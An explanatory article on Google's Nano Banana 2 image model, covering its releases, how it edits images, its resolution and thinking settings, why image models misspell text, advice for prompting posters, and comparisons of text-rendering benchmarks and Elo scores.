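# Text rendering, translation and photo restoration in Google's Nano Banana 2

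## Nano Banana 2 and the two models before it

Nano Banana 2 is a Google AI model that makes pictures from written descriptions and edits existing ones. Its official name is Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and it belongs to Gemini, Google's family of AI models that work with text, images and sound. Google released it on 26 February 2026. People use the Nano Banana models to put readable words into posters and diagrams, translate the words in a picture, and repair or color old photos.

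Fortin, Vernade and colleagues (2025) announced the first model nicknamed Nano Banana on 26 August 2025 in *Introducing Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, our state-of-the-art image model*. According to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it brought more than 10 million new users to the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, within weeks. Nano Banana Pro followed in November. Google uses "Flash" for its faster, cheaper models and "Pro" for its larger, slower ones, so Nano Banana 2, a Flash model, is the direct successor of the first Nano Banana, although Google advertised it mainly as a way to get Pro's abilities at Flash speed.

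| Common name | Official name | Release date |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 26 August 2025 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 20 November 2025 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 26 February 2026 |

All three dates are for early versions. Google's changelog for the Gemini API, which other companies' software uses to call the models, lists 28 May 2026 as the general release date of both Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro. It lists one new ability for that release, making a still image from a video, which only Nano Banana 2 has. In October, Google deprecated Nano Banana 2 in favor of an update, Nano Banana 2.1, without setting a shutdown date.

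The official names are easy to mix up. One copy of Google's developer page *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* describes Nano Banana 2 as the counterpart of "Gemini 3.1 Pro Image". The changelog lists no model of that name, and the name is almost certainly a mistake for Gemini 3 Pro Image.

### What Google claimed at launch

Google published two main posts on launch day, one for the general public and one for developers. In the public one, *Nano Banana 2*, Raisinghani (2026) promised "accurate, legible text for marketing mockups or greeting cards" and wrote that users can translate and localize text within an image. Localizing can change the surroundings as well as the words. Raisinghani's example starts with a small illustrated sign asking visitors to observe the wildlife from a distance. A second prompt asks the model to move the whole concept to an Indian setting and put all the text into Hindi.

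In the developer post, *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*, Fortin and Alessio (2026) were a little more careful about text, claiming "more reliable text rendering" than previous Flash image models had. This compares Nano Banana 2 with the first Nano Banana but not with Pro. They also presented a demonstration app, Global Ad Localizer, which translates an advertisement for several markets and adapts its visuals.

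The text of both posts omits how often the spelling or translation is correct. On its product page for the model, Google DeepMind, the Google division that develops Gemini, tells users to check their images carefully, including any text in them. It warns that the model can get spelling, small faces and fine details wrong, and that translations can contain errors in grammar or idiom. The warning about small faces is relevant to restoring old group portraits.

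Google doesn't claim in either launch post that Nano Banana 2 restores or colorizes old photos. The closest official claim is about the first Nano Banana. Fortin and colleagues listed adding color to a black-and-white photo as a possible edit, along with blurring a background and removing a stain from a T-shirt. Nano Banana 2's model card, a short technical document that accompanies a release, is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026). Its editing tests cover characters, objects, style changes and several other categories, but not restoration. Anyone who repairs a photo with the model is relying on its general editing ability.

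### The default in the Gemini app

On launch day, Google began rolling out Nano Banana 2 as the image model for everyone in the Gemini app, where it replaced Nano Banana Pro in the Fast, Thinking and Pro modes. Subscribers to the paid Google AI Pro and Google AI Ultra plans could still use the older model by generating an image, opening the three-dot menu and regenerating the image with Nano Banana Pro. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app* (2026) describes the same route for business customers who already had access to Nano Banana Pro. Paying subscribers now get Nano Banana 2.1 by default and, according to Google's *Nano Banana 2.1*, can redo an image with Nano Banana Pro by choosing "Redo with Pro" from the menu.

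A user report that mentions only "Gemini Pro" does not identify the image model, because "Pro" was the name of a mode, a subscription and an image model. Someone who paid for the Pro plan, picked the Pro mode and asked for a restored photo in March 2026 would have received an image made by Nano Banana 2, unless they then used the menu.

### How the model edits a picture

To edit a picture, the user sends it to the model with an instruction in ordinary words, and the model returns a new picture. Google's developer guide, *Nano Banana image generation*, uses the same command for editing as for making a picture from scratch, except that the editing request contains an image as well as text. The guide's sample requests don't mark which pixels the model may change.

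Some older tools do have such a marker. Imagen 3, an earlier Google image model, accepted a mask, a second image that shows the area to alter. In March 2026, Google told Imagen 3 users to move to the first Nano Banana. One developer objected on Google's forum that the replacement did not appear to support masks (*Imagen-3.0-capability-001 retiring June 30*, 2026). For the Nano Banana models, Google's guide recommends describing the area in words, which it calls "semantic masking". In its example, the user asks to change a blue sofa to a brown leather one and keep the rest of the room, including the pillows and lighting, the same.

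A mask lets software keep the original pixels everywhere outside the marked area, but a written instruction doesn't guarantee this because the model may follow it badly. The evidence suggests that the model redraws the whole picture, though Google does not say so explicitly. The output is a complete new image, and it always carries SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google embeds in the picture. In the model card, Google DeepMind reports that characters do not always match between the input and the output. It also seems to count occasional copying and pasting from the user's image as a fault, which would be strange if the model normally preserved the unedited parts by copying them. Another fault is "persistent ink", in which marks a user scribbles on a photo to show where to make a change can remain in the result.

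So the pillows in the edited living room are probably new drawings that closely resemble the old ones. Users usually don't mind this, but it matters much more when they want to correct one word on a poster that also has a phone number, or remove a scratch near a grandparent's face, because the model may redraw the number or the face as well. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, calls unrequested changes a common issue with AI image editors, and Google says its later version makes fewer of them.

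Repeated editing adds to the risk. Google recommends making small changes one at a time in conversation, and the sample code in its guide sends the model's previous output back as the starting point for a follow-up request. Each further edit then redraws an image the model has already redrawn, so small departures from the original can add up. Starting from the original file for each attempt avoids this, but requires asking for all the changes at once.

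Software around the model can give users finer control. Google Pics, a design tool that Google announced in May 2026, initially ran on Nano Banana 2. The Next Web's *Google announces Pics, a Workspace-native AI image generator* (2026) reports that users could move, resize or translate single elements without regenerating the whole composition. Pics still made some unrequested changes, since Gangwar reported fewer of them when it switched to Nano Banana 2.1.

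### What Google discloses about the design

Google discloses very little about how it built Nano Banana 2. In the model card, Google DeepMind writes that the model is "based on Gemini 3 Flash", a fast general-purpose model, and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the architecture and training data. It adds that Google trained Nano Banana 2 on its own chips, TPUs.

*Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* describes Nano Banana 2 as a mixture-of-experts transformer, a type of neural network that passes each piece of the input through only a few of its many specialized parts, plus a rendering model that produces the pixels. According to the article, Google has not disclosed the rendering model, the parameter count or the training methods. People outside Google can see that Nano Banana 2 misspells a word or alters a face, but they can only guess which component caused the error.

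### Resolution, thinking level and search grounding

Three settings affect the output enough that a test result means little without them.

Nano Banana 2 offers four output resolutions (the size of the finished image in pixels), with 1K as the default. The token counts below come from Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*. Tokens are the units of data that the model takes in and produces, and Google bills by the token.

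| Setting | Square image, in pixels | Approximate megapixels | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 px | 512 × 512 | 0.25 | 747 |
| 1K | 1024 × 1024 | 1 | 1,120 |
| 2K | 2048 × 2048 | 4 | 1,680 |
| 4K | 4096 × 4096 | 16 | 2,520 |

At launch, the Gemini app gave free users 1K images and paying users 2K images. A 1K image is about one megapixel, which is smaller than a decent scan of a print, so free users can get back a smaller picture than they uploaded.

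A higher resolution setting adds pixels but no information about the original. Someone who uploads a 600 by 600 pixel scan and asks for a square 4K image gets more than 40 output pixels for every input pixel, and the model has to supply the extra detail. Something similar may happen inside the model, since a 4K image has 16 times as many pixels as a 1K image but only 2.25 times as many tokens. If those counts reflect how the model works, and are not just a billing rule, much of the extra detail at 4K comes from the rendering stage.

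The thinking level sets how much the model reasons before it draws. For a complex request, the model can produce up to two interim images to test the composition, and the user receives the last image from this process. Developers can choose between "minimal", the default, and "high". They cannot switch thinking off, and Google notes that even "minimal" involves some. More thinking takes longer, but Fortin and Alessio claim that it significantly improves quality and makes the model follow prompts more closely.

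With search grounding, the model runs a Google search and uses the results when it draws. This helps because the model's built-in knowledge ends in January 2025. Web search supplies facts, such as a weather forecast for a chart. Nano Banana 2 added image search, which supplies visual references, such as pictures of a rare butterfly. Google does not allow image search to look for people. Grounding might help with a building or a car in the background of an old photo, but the model can't use it to find out what a person in the photo looked like.

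### How to read an Elo score

Many comparisons of image models use Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. People see two models' outputs for the same request and vote for the one they prefer. After many votes, each model gets a rating such that the gaps between ratings match the share of votes each model wins as closely as possible. On the conventional scale, the chance that a model wins a single vote is

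P = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the rival's lead in points. If the two models are level, d is 0 and P is 50%. A model that trails by 100 points should win about 36% of votes, and one that trails by 400 about 9%. When the model is ahead, d is negative and P rises above 50%. Only the gap matters, so a score of 1,050 means nothing by itself, and scores from two different leaderboards are not comparable.

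In Google's own tests with human raters, Nano Banana 2 scored 1,047 for general editing, Nano Banana Pro 1,051 and the first Nano Banana 913, each plus or minus about 10 points, according to the model card. Google DeepMind does not state its scale, but on the conventional one Nano Banana 2 would win about 68% of votes against the first Nano Banana and 49% against Pro. The 4-point gap between Nano Banana 2 and Pro is well within the margins, so the test does not show which is better.

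The same tests roughly measure how much the settings help. With thinking and both kinds of search switched on, Nano Banana 2 scored 1,065 for general editing, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against itself with them off. For the factual accuracy of infographics, it gained 40 points, or about 56% of votes. Both gains are modest, but the second is larger because infographics contain facts the model can look up.

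An Elo score measures which output people preferred, but not why. A voter who never sees the original photo, or doesn't compare it closely with the output, may well choose a sharp but invented face over a blurred but accurate one.

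## Generating an image with correct text in it

Text is easier to judge than a restored face, because the person who wrote the prompt knows which letters should be in the picture, such as the date on a poster. Image models were notoriously bad at rendering text until recently, and the reasons help predict where Nano Banana 2 still makes mistakes.

### Why image models misspell words

A word processor looks up the shape of each letter in a font file, so a misspelled word is normally the user's mistake. An image model has to determine from the prompt which letters it needs and then generate them as part of the picture, the same way it generates leaves or bricks.

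Most language models don't receive text as letters, which makes it harder for them to work out how a word is spelled. Software first cuts the prompt's text into tokens, which are chunks of characters and often whole words, and replaces each token with a number. The model may get a single number for "coffee", and that number doesn't show that the word has two f's.

In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022), Liu, Garrette and colleagues measured how much this matters. The image models they tested are long obsolete, but the paper is still a careful experiment on the cause. They gave language models single words and asked for the letters one by one. T5-XXL, whose text encoder Google used in its first Imagen model, spelled only 66% of the most common English words correctly. ByT5-XXL, a similar model that processes text as bytes (roughly, letter by letter), spelled 98% correctly.

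T5 did worse on the most common words than on somewhat rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to how T5 splits words into tokens. It represents 87% of the most common words as a single token, which contains no information about individual letters, while it splits rarer words into several tokens that reveal some of the spelling.

They then trained five image models, two that had no access to individual characters and three that did. Each model had to draw signs showing 500 different words, one word per sign, and text-recognition software checked the spelling. The models with access to characters did better. On rare words, they beat other image models of the time by more than 30 percentage points, despite training on far fewer examples.

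This probably explains only a few of Nano Banana 2's errors. In the same spelling test, PaLM, a much larger Google language model with 540 billion parameters, spelled at least 99% of English words correctly without direct access to their letters. A big enough model learns to spell from its training text. Google based Nano Banana 2 on Gemini 3 Flash, which is far more capable than PaLM and can presumably spell "coffee". More of the errors that remain probably come from drawing the letters, though people outside Google can't confirm this.

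Text must be drawn precisely because a stray stroke can turn a "c" into an "e" or a 3 into an 8, whereas a misplaced twig of the same size would usually go unnoticed.

Longer text also gives the model more chances to fail. Liu and colleagues saw misspelled, dropped and repeated words in images from the models of 2022, as well as misshapen letters, and errors became more common as the requested text got longer. Simple probability predicts this. If a model draws each word correctly with probability p, and errors in different words are independent, the chance that all n words are correct is

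P = p^n

With p at 99.5%, a three-word headline comes out perfect about 98.5% of the time, but a 100-word infographic only about 61% of the time. (The 99.5% is an example, not a measurement of any Nano Banana model.)

In practice the errors may not be independent. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, made many infographics with Nano Banana Pro. Its *Addressing The Text Rendering & Translation Issues* reports that the text in the vast majority was nearly flawless, while a few images had errors all over, some with many nearly illegible areas. If Nano Banana 2 behaves the same way, a user will get more perfect images than the formula predicts and a few that are beyond repair. It makes sense to throw those away and generate again.

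### How many pixels a letter gets

Dividing the image's width in pixels by the number of characters in the longest line gives a rough idea of whether the text will be readable. A 60-character line leaves about 17 pixels for each character and the gap beside it in an image 1,024 pixels wide (1K), and about 68 in one 4,096 pixels wide (4K). In an ordinary font, the letters' strokes would be two or three pixels thick at 1K and about ten at 4K.

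The prices below are those that developers paid per image at launch, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*.

| Setting (square image) | Pixels per character in a 60-character line | Price per image |
|---|---|---|
| 512 px | 9 | $0.045 |
| 1K | 17 | $0.067 |
| 2K | 34 | $0.101 |
| 4K | 68 | $0.151 |

Real layouts leave less room for each character. With a margin of a tenth of the width on each side, the 1K figure falls to about 14 pixels. An infographic with three columns of 30 characters each leaves about 11 pixels per character at 1K, even without margins.

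A width of 17 pixels should be enough for a legible letter, since ordinary software needs only half that. So when Nano Banana 2 blurs a line at 1K, the number of pixels can't fully explain it. The number of tokens may also matter. On a 1K page with 2,000 characters, each of the image's 1,120 tokens would have to represent almost two characters as well as the background. Because the number of tokens grows much more slowly than the number of pixels, 4K may help with small text less than the table suggests.

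### The weaknesses Google lists

Google DeepMind's model card describes text rendering as "poor in small text (often blurry in 1k model), long paragraphs, page length". "Page length" presumably means text that fills a whole page. Several other limitations on the card's list can also spoil an image with text in it. The right-hand column gives illustrative examples, which do not come from Google.

| Listed weakness | How it might look |
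|---|---|
| Small text, often blurry at 1K | The headline is sharp, but the phone number below it is a gray smear in which 3 and 8 look alike |
| Long paragraphs | The first lines read well, then a word repeats or turns into shapes that only resemble letters |
| Page length | A newspaper page has readable headlines above columns of unreadable print |
| Partial instruction following in masked or doodled edits | The user circles a wrong date, and the model changes its color but not the number |
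| Confusion about left and right | The labels on the two halves of a diagram swap places |
| Limited 3D reasoning | The words on a bottle lie flat instead of following its curve |
| Limited world knowledge and factuality | A neat, correctly spelled label names the wrong kind of cloud |

The list also includes imperfect character consistency, where "character" means a person or other figure, not a letter. The remaining items are the copying and persistent ink described earlier, occasional delays and timeouts, and the "hallucinations" common to this type of model. Google DeepMind doesn't say how often any of these happen.

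Nano Banana 2 Lite, a cheaper and faster related model, has the same weakness with small text, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image*. Google notes in its developer guide that Lite produces only 1K images, so users have fewer ways around the problem.

### From wording to finished image

Suppose a library wants a poster for a book sale. The advice below on getting its text right comes mainly from Google's developer guide and *The ultimate Nano Banana prompting guide* by Davaajav and Chinoy (2026). Davaajav and Chinoy, who work for Google Cloud, say they spent weeks testing Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, but they don't report how much each tip improved the results. Most of the tips take so little effort that they are worth trying anyway.

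The librarian should settle the exact wording before asking for a picture, because the model has to make up any words the prompt leaves open. A sample prompt in Google's guide describes a magazine cover with an issue number in the corner but doesn't give the number, so the model invents one, which is fine for a demonstration but not for a real magazine. Davaajav and Chinoy recommend discussing the text with the model first and then asking for the image, which they say works best. This also lets the user correct the wording while it is still ordinary text and easy to change.

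The next step is to put the words in quotation marks, which separate the text the model should draw from the description of the picture. Without them, a request such as "a sign saying welcome in large red letters" could be ambiguous. Both guides use quotation marks in their templates or advice, though they aren't strictly necessary, since Google's magazine prompt asks for the words Nano Banana without them.

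The prompt should then give each line a position, a size and a style of lettering. Davaajav and Chinoy's example is an advertisement for a face cream with three lines of text. "GLOW" goes at the top in a flowing script, "10% OFF" in the middle in heavy block letters and "Your First Order" at the bottom in a thin font. This leaves fewer choices to the model. Google recommends describing the font's style, while Davaajav and Chinoy also suggest naming a font and even a size, as in "Century Gothic 12px font". Copying that size would be a mistake, because letters in a real 12-pixel font are only about six pixels wide in a 1,024-pixel image, and the model draws such small text badly.

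The model may also add unwanted text, such as invented titles in a picture of books. Google's magazine prompt tries to prevent this with the instruction "No other text". Davaajav and Chinoy advise against negative instructions in general and would describe an "empty street" rather than one with "no cars". For the library, that means asking for books with plain, blank covers. It makes sense to use both methods in the same prompt.

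The finished prompt might look like this:

> Create a vertical poster for a library book sale. At the top, write "BOOK SALE" in very large, bold, sans-serif letters. Directly below, write "Saturday 14 March, 10 am to 4 pm" in medium-sized letters of the same style. At the bottom, write "Room 12, Elm Street Library". In the middle, show a stack of old books with plain, blank covers on a cream background. Do not include any other text.

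The longest line here has 32 characters, so 1K would probably do. For a poster with a paragraph of small print, 2K or 4K is better, and at launch prices 4K cost only about eight cents more than 1K. The GDELT Project's experience supports this, though it dealt with the illegible text in its Nano Banana Pro infographics by changing both the resolution and the prompt, so its report doesn't show how much the resolution contributed. The API requires a capital K in the setting and rejects "4k".

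Shortening the text is often a better fix than raising the resolution. Halving the number of letters in a line doubles the space for each one at any resolution, and the model has fewer letters to get wrong.

Developers can also raise the thinking level, which Fortin and Alessio recommend for complex prompts. A higher level suits an infographic with a dozen labels better than a poster with three lines of text. There is little evidence that it helps with spelling, since Google DeepMind's infographic scores are for factual accuracy and for thinking combined with search. Google also charges for the thinking tokens.

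Once the image is generated, the safest way to proofread it is to open it at full size and compare its text with the agreed wording character by character, starting with the numbers. Readers often mentally correct a misspelled word such as "library" without noticing, and a wrong room number doesn't look like an error at all. Text-recognition software, which Liu and colleagues used to check thousands of images, can speed this up for anyone making posters in bulk. However, it can miss a malformed letter by recognizing it as the intended one. Liu and colleagues also set their check to ignore capitalization, which might matter for a brand name. The background needs checking too, since the model may have added unwanted text, such as titles on books that were meant to be blank.

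If one item is wrong, the user can ask for that correction alone, as in Google's sofa example. For details that must survive an edit, such as a face or a logo, Google also recommends describing them at length in the request. Applied to text, this would mean repeating the lines that are already correct:

> Change only the room number at the bottom from "Room 72" to "Room 12". Keep everything else exactly the same, including "BOOK SALE" and "Saturday 14 March, 10 am to 4 pm".

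Correcting one item at a time makes it easier to see what each edit did. But the model probably redraws the whole poster every time, so the user has to proofread even the lines that were already correct. After two or three failed corrections, starting over is usually better.

The user can also avoid the problem by adding the text later. Google's guide has a template for pictures with a large empty area for this purpose. The librarian could ask for the stack of books below a blank cream background and type the words in any design program, where the letters come from a font. This takes a few more minutes and loses effects that are hard to produce by hand, such as the New York skyline visible only inside the letters of the city's name in one of Davaajav and Chinoy's examples. But it is hard to justify letting an image model draw the digits of a phone number, a price or a dosage.

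### Correct spelling and false facts

Proofreading against the agreed wording finds spelling errors but not false statements. Google DeepMind's product page for the model lists the two as separate limitations, "visual and text fidelity" and "data and factual accuracy".

Two of the infographic prompts that Raisinghani published at launch show how the second kind of error can arise. One asks for a comparison of three types of clouds, cumulus, stratus and cirrus, with a bold label on each panel. The prompt includes the three names, so anyone can check their spelling, but only someone who knows clouds can tell whether the model has put "Cirrus" above a cirrus cloud. The other asks for an explanation of the water cycle without supplying any of the wording, so the facts, the labels and the direction of the arrows all come from the model and need checking against a reliable source.

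Better text rendering makes factual errors in an image harder to notice. Readers were unlikely to trust an infographic full of garbled words, but now that the lettering can be crisp, a wrong figure looks as authoritative as a correct one.

Search grounding can supply facts that the model lacks, but it can also bring in material the user didn't want. A reviewer for the consumer technology site Techlicious gave the first Nano Banana an article about storing the recovery key for an encrypted Windows drive and asked for an infographic. The model also used other websites, which the reviewer didn't consider an improvement. When the reviewer told it to use only the article, it produced an infographic full of made-up words.

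Raisinghani recommended Nano Banana Pro over Nano Banana 2 for work that needs "maximum factual accuracy". With either model, users can remove much of the risk of error by taking every label and number from a source they trust and including it in the prompt. The model then only has to copy the text and match it to the right part of the picture.

### Uses and hands-on tests

Google's launch material covers marketing mockups, greeting cards, signs, diagrams made from notes, and data visualizations. Fortin and Alessio also had software developers in mind and mention tools that generate user interfaces, where every button needs a readable label. Google suggests logos, invitations, posters and comics on its current page for the Gemini app. Most of these need only a few large words, which suits the model. Infographics and comics are harder because they combine many short pieces of text that must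 each be in the right place. For comics, Google's developer guide recommends Nano Banana 2 or Nano Banana Pro when text accuracy matters.

Google advertises these uses, but independent tests of them are few and informal. In a launch review on longform.social, the reviewer asked Nano Banana 2 for images with billboards, signs, newspapers and other objects that carry text. The reviewer reported that the model performed "like a champ" and largely avoided the gibberish typical of earlier image generators. That is encouraging, especially for newspapers, but a billboard can be free of gibberish and still be unusable because one letter is wrong. The reviewer also chose objects that appear in a scene, where a viewer may never read the small print.

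The other hands-on results are for different versions, so they are weak evidence about Nano Banana 2. The Techlicious reviewer also tried Nano Banana Pro's infographics and found that they had definitely improved on the first model's but were still "a work in progress". The GDELT Project was more positive, calling Pro a watershed for infographics. Both assessments could be right if Pro usually succeeds but occasionally fails badly, since a quick test can easily produce one of the failures.

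Gangwar reports that, according to Google, the model's successor, Nano Banana 2.1, produces cleaner and more accurate text in new images and when it edits the words in existing ones. Google Pics began switching to it on 16 November 2026, and Google allowed up to three days for the change to reach everyone. A misspelled poster made in Pics before that date therefore came from Nano Banana 2, and one made in December came from Nano Banana 2.1.

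## How accurately the three models write text

Researchers measure text accuracy in two main ways. In one, a program reads the words in the finished image and checks their spelling against the words in the prompt. In the other, people vote between two models' images, which produces the Elo scores described earlier, though these votes may also reflect layout and taste. The Nano Banana models have been tested both ways, but the results cover different versions and tasks, and they don't all agree.

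### Word accuracy and edit distance

Word accuracy is the share of the requested words that appear correctly. If the library's poster should read "Room 12, Elm Street Library" and the model draws "Room 72, Elm Street Libary", three of the five words are right, so the line scores 60%.

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Here it is two, because the 7 must become a 1 and "Libary" needs another r. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers commonly divide by the length of the longer one, which is 27 characters here, and subtract the result from 1 so that higher is better:

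1 − 2/27 ≈ 0.93

Papers often call this score "normalized edit distance", or NED, even though it measures similarity. The same line scores 60% on one measure and 93% on the other. Both measures give the two mistakes equal weight, although the missing r is only a spelling mistake and the 7 would send visitors to the wrong room.

A high word score can still mean a faulty poster, because the score is an average over words and a poster needs every word to be right. If errors are independent, the formula from the previous section, P = p^n, gives these chances of a perfect image:

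| Word accuracy | 3-word headline | 20-word poster | 100-word infographic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

A model would need a word accuracy of about 99.7% to get 95% of its 20-word posters completely right. Real models may do somewhat better than the table's figures, since errors seem to cluster in a few bad images, as the GDELT Project found with Nano Banana Pro. *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* (2026) reports both the share of characters that are clearly readable and the share of images in which all the text is clearly readable. Most of the models it covers did well on the first measure, but some did worse on the second because of blurred characters or layout problems.

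### Extra words and misread letters

A score based only on the requested words can miss extra text, so *WeGenBench* (2026) reports two figures. Recall is the share of the requested characters that appear in the image, and precision is the share of the characters in the image that the prompt requested. Nano Banana 2 had a recall of 0.82 but a precision of 0.43, which means it drew most of the requested text but even more text that was wrong or unrequested.

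*WeGenBench* attributes this to "massive hallucinations and typographical noise". That may be too harsh, because OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which does very well in other tests of text, had a precision of only 0.52. Both models may tend to fill a street or a shelf with plausible signs and labels, which lowers their scores here but wouldn't bother every user. Models can avoid much of this, though, since ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 had a precision of 0.75 with a recall of 0.91. On a poster, any extra text is a fault, so this result is a good reason to keep "Do not include any other text" in the prompt.

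A model can also put correct words in the wrong place, so *UltraText Bench* (2026) rates position, layout and how well the text fits the scene, as well as accuracy, completeness and readability.

The program that reads the image also makes mistakes. Developers train text-recognition software to work out the intended word even when part of it is hidden, so it is poorly suited to spotting errors. *TextPecker* (2026) found that both specialist text-recognition programs and leading general-purpose AI models almost completely failed to notice malformed characters. According to *TextVerifier* (2026), a wrong letter in English usually changes the word the software reads, so the check catches it. But the software usually reads a malformed Chinese character as the intended one and misses the error. High scores for Chinese text are therefore less trustworthy than high scores for English.

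*Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation* compared two text-recognition programs and got consistent error rates, which suggests that the choice of program matters little. But two programs with the same training goal could easily miss the same errors. *WeGenBench* is more informative because it scored the same images with ordinary text recognition and with TextPecker's method, which is meant to detect malformed characters. Nano Banana 2's recall fell only slightly, from 0.85 with the ordinary software to 0.82 with TextPecker, while GPT Image 2's fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Both drops are what one would expect if ordinary software accepts some badly drawn characters as correct.

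### Google's Elo scores for text

Google DeepMind has published relevant votes in three model cards: the *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) for Nano Banana Pro, the February 2026 card for Nano Banana 2, and the June 2026 card for Nano Banana 2 Lite. The Lite card also has scores for the three main models.

| Card | Test | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | First Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
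| November 2025 | Text rendering | not released yet | 1,198 ± 18, search on | 997 ± 10 |
| November 2025 | Text editing | not released yet | 1,202 ± 23, search on | 1,001 ± 10 |
| February 2026 | Infographics (factuality) | 1,114 ± 14 with thinking and search, 1,074 ± 12 without | 1,102 ± 13 | 881 ± 13 |
| June 2026 | Text editing | 1,107 ± 10 | 1,076 ± 8 | 823 ± 11 |

The conditions are incomplete. The November card gives no thinking setting for Pro, the February card gives no settings for Pro at all, and the June card specifies thinking only for Lite. With the Elo formula given earlier, and assuming that Google uses the conventional scale, the gaps convert into these shares of the vote:

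| Comparison | Gap in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Pro against the first Nano Banana, text rendering, November | +201 | 76% |
| Pro against the first Nano Banana, text editing, November | +201 | 76% |
| Pro against the first Nano Banana, text editing, June | +253 | 81% |
| Nano Banana 2 against the first Nano Banana, text editing, June | +284 | 84% |
| Nano Banana 2 against Pro, text editing, June | +31 | 54% |
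| Nano Banana 2 with thinking and search against Pro, infographics, February | +12 | 52% |
| Nano Banana 2 without them against Pro, infographics, February | −28 | 46% |

Scores are directly comparable only within a card, because each card has its own set of rival models and possibly its own prompts. In text editing, Pro is 31 points behind Nano Banana 2 in the June card, where raters compared both models in the same test, but subtracting Nano Banana 2's June score of 1,107 from Pro's November score of 1,202 would put Pro 95 points ahead. The gap between the same two models can be compared across cards, with some caution. Pro led the first Nano Banana in text editing by 201 points in one card and 253 in the other, so both cards show a large improvement.

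The June result is the best evidence Google offers that Nano Banana 2 matches Pro on text. The 31-point gap is larger than the two margins of error combined, so Google's raters probably preferred Nano Banana 2's text edits, though only slightly. On the infographics test, which measures factual accuracy rather than lettering, Nano Banana 2 scored about the same as Pro when it had thinking and search, and slightly lower without them.

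Google DeepMind lists text rendering among the things it tested in both 2026 cards (the June card specifies "i18n", or international, text rendering), but it doesn't publish the scores. Its published numbers therefore support equality with Pro at changing text in an existing picture, but they don't cover writing text in a new one, which is what most people making a poster want.

In the June card, Lite scored 961 for text editing with thinking and 968 without, a difference well within the margins of error, so thinking doesn't seem to have helped it with text. The same may not be true of Nano Banana 2, but the result is a reason to doubt that a higher thinking level fixes spelling. A model that Google DeepMind labels "GPT 2 Response API Low", presumably GPT Image 2 at a low quality setting, outscored Google's models. Its score of 1,178 implies that it would win about 60% of votes against Nano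 Banana 2.

### LongText-Bench and CVTG-2K

LongText-Bench and CVTG-2K, both described in *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), are two of the most common public tests of text in images. LongText-Bench asks for long text in English or Chinese and mainly measures whether the model copies it correctly, so it exposes words that a model drops, repeats or garbles as the text gets longer. The prompts in CVTG-2K are for advertisements, posters, memes and street views, and each contains two to five separate pieces of English text. Its scores are word accuracy, normalized edit distance (NED) and CLIPScore, which measures how well the whole image matches the prompt.

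Chen and colleagues don't include the Nano Banana models in their tables for these two tests, but their scores for four models with publicly available weights show how the tests behave. Different teams ran many of these tests, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Model | LongText-Bench, English | LongText-Bench, Chinese | CVTG-2K word accuracy | CVTG-2K NED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image 2512 | 0.956 | 0.965 | 0.838 | 0.918 |
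| Qwen-Image | 0.943 | 0.946 | 0.829 | 0.912 |
| Z-Image | 0.935 | 0.936 | 0.867 | 0.937 |
| LLaDA-Image | 0.923 | 0.913 | 0.875 | 0.945 |

The two tests rank the models differently. LLaDA-Image is last of the four for long text in both languages but first on CVTG-2K, while Qwen-Image 2512 leads on long text and comes third on CVTG-2K. Some of the difference may come from developers optimizing for one test or the other. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes CVTG-2K as a default test in recent technical reports, which gives developers a reason to do well on it.

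Strong models are hard to tell apart on the English half of LongText-Bench because their scores are close to the maximum. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) reports a score of 98.8 out of 100 for SenseNova-U1.5. The Chinese half separates the four models in the table slightly more, with scores from 0.913 for LLaDA-Image to 0.965 for Qwen-Image 2512. CVTG-2K leaves somewhat more room for improvement. The survey put typical scores for leading models at 0.83 to 0.87 in April 2026, and SenseNova-U1.5 had reached 0.948 by November. Accuracy also tends to fall as a prompt asks for more pieces of text. In Chen and colleagues' table, for example, LongCat-Image drops from 0.912 with two pieces to 0.831 with five.

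The text-rendering table in *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* directly compares Nano Banana 2 and Pro on the English versions of these tests.

### GEMS and Qwen-Image-Bench

*GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents software that has an image model try again until a second AI model finds that the picture meets the request. The paper reports results for Nano Banana 2, run at 1K, on GenEval2, a test of whether the right objects appear in the right number, position and so on. Nano Banana 2 scored higher than the first Nano Banana on position (83.7 against 70.2) and lower on actions (56.1 against 86.7), but neither score measures how accurately it writes text.

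The paper does include the first Nano Banana's text scores on a bilingual test called OneIG: 0.894 in English and only 0.276 in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT Image 1 scored 0.857 and 0.650. So the first model was already decent at English, and much of the room for improvement was in other scripts. *LoGAN* (2026), a paper on adapting lettering to other languages, found Pro significantly better at this than the first Nano Banana.

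He and colleagues also warn that asking a chatbot to improve a prompt can make the text in the image less accurate. When an AI model rewrote the prompts for Z-Image-Turbo, a small image model, its English score on LongText-Bench fell from 0.912 to 0.571. They explain that general-purpose rewriting often fails to preserve the exact text. Their own software, which checks each image and revises the prompt, raised the score to 0.952. Nano Banana 2 may respond differently, but it is easy to check that a rewritten prompt still contains the agreed wording.

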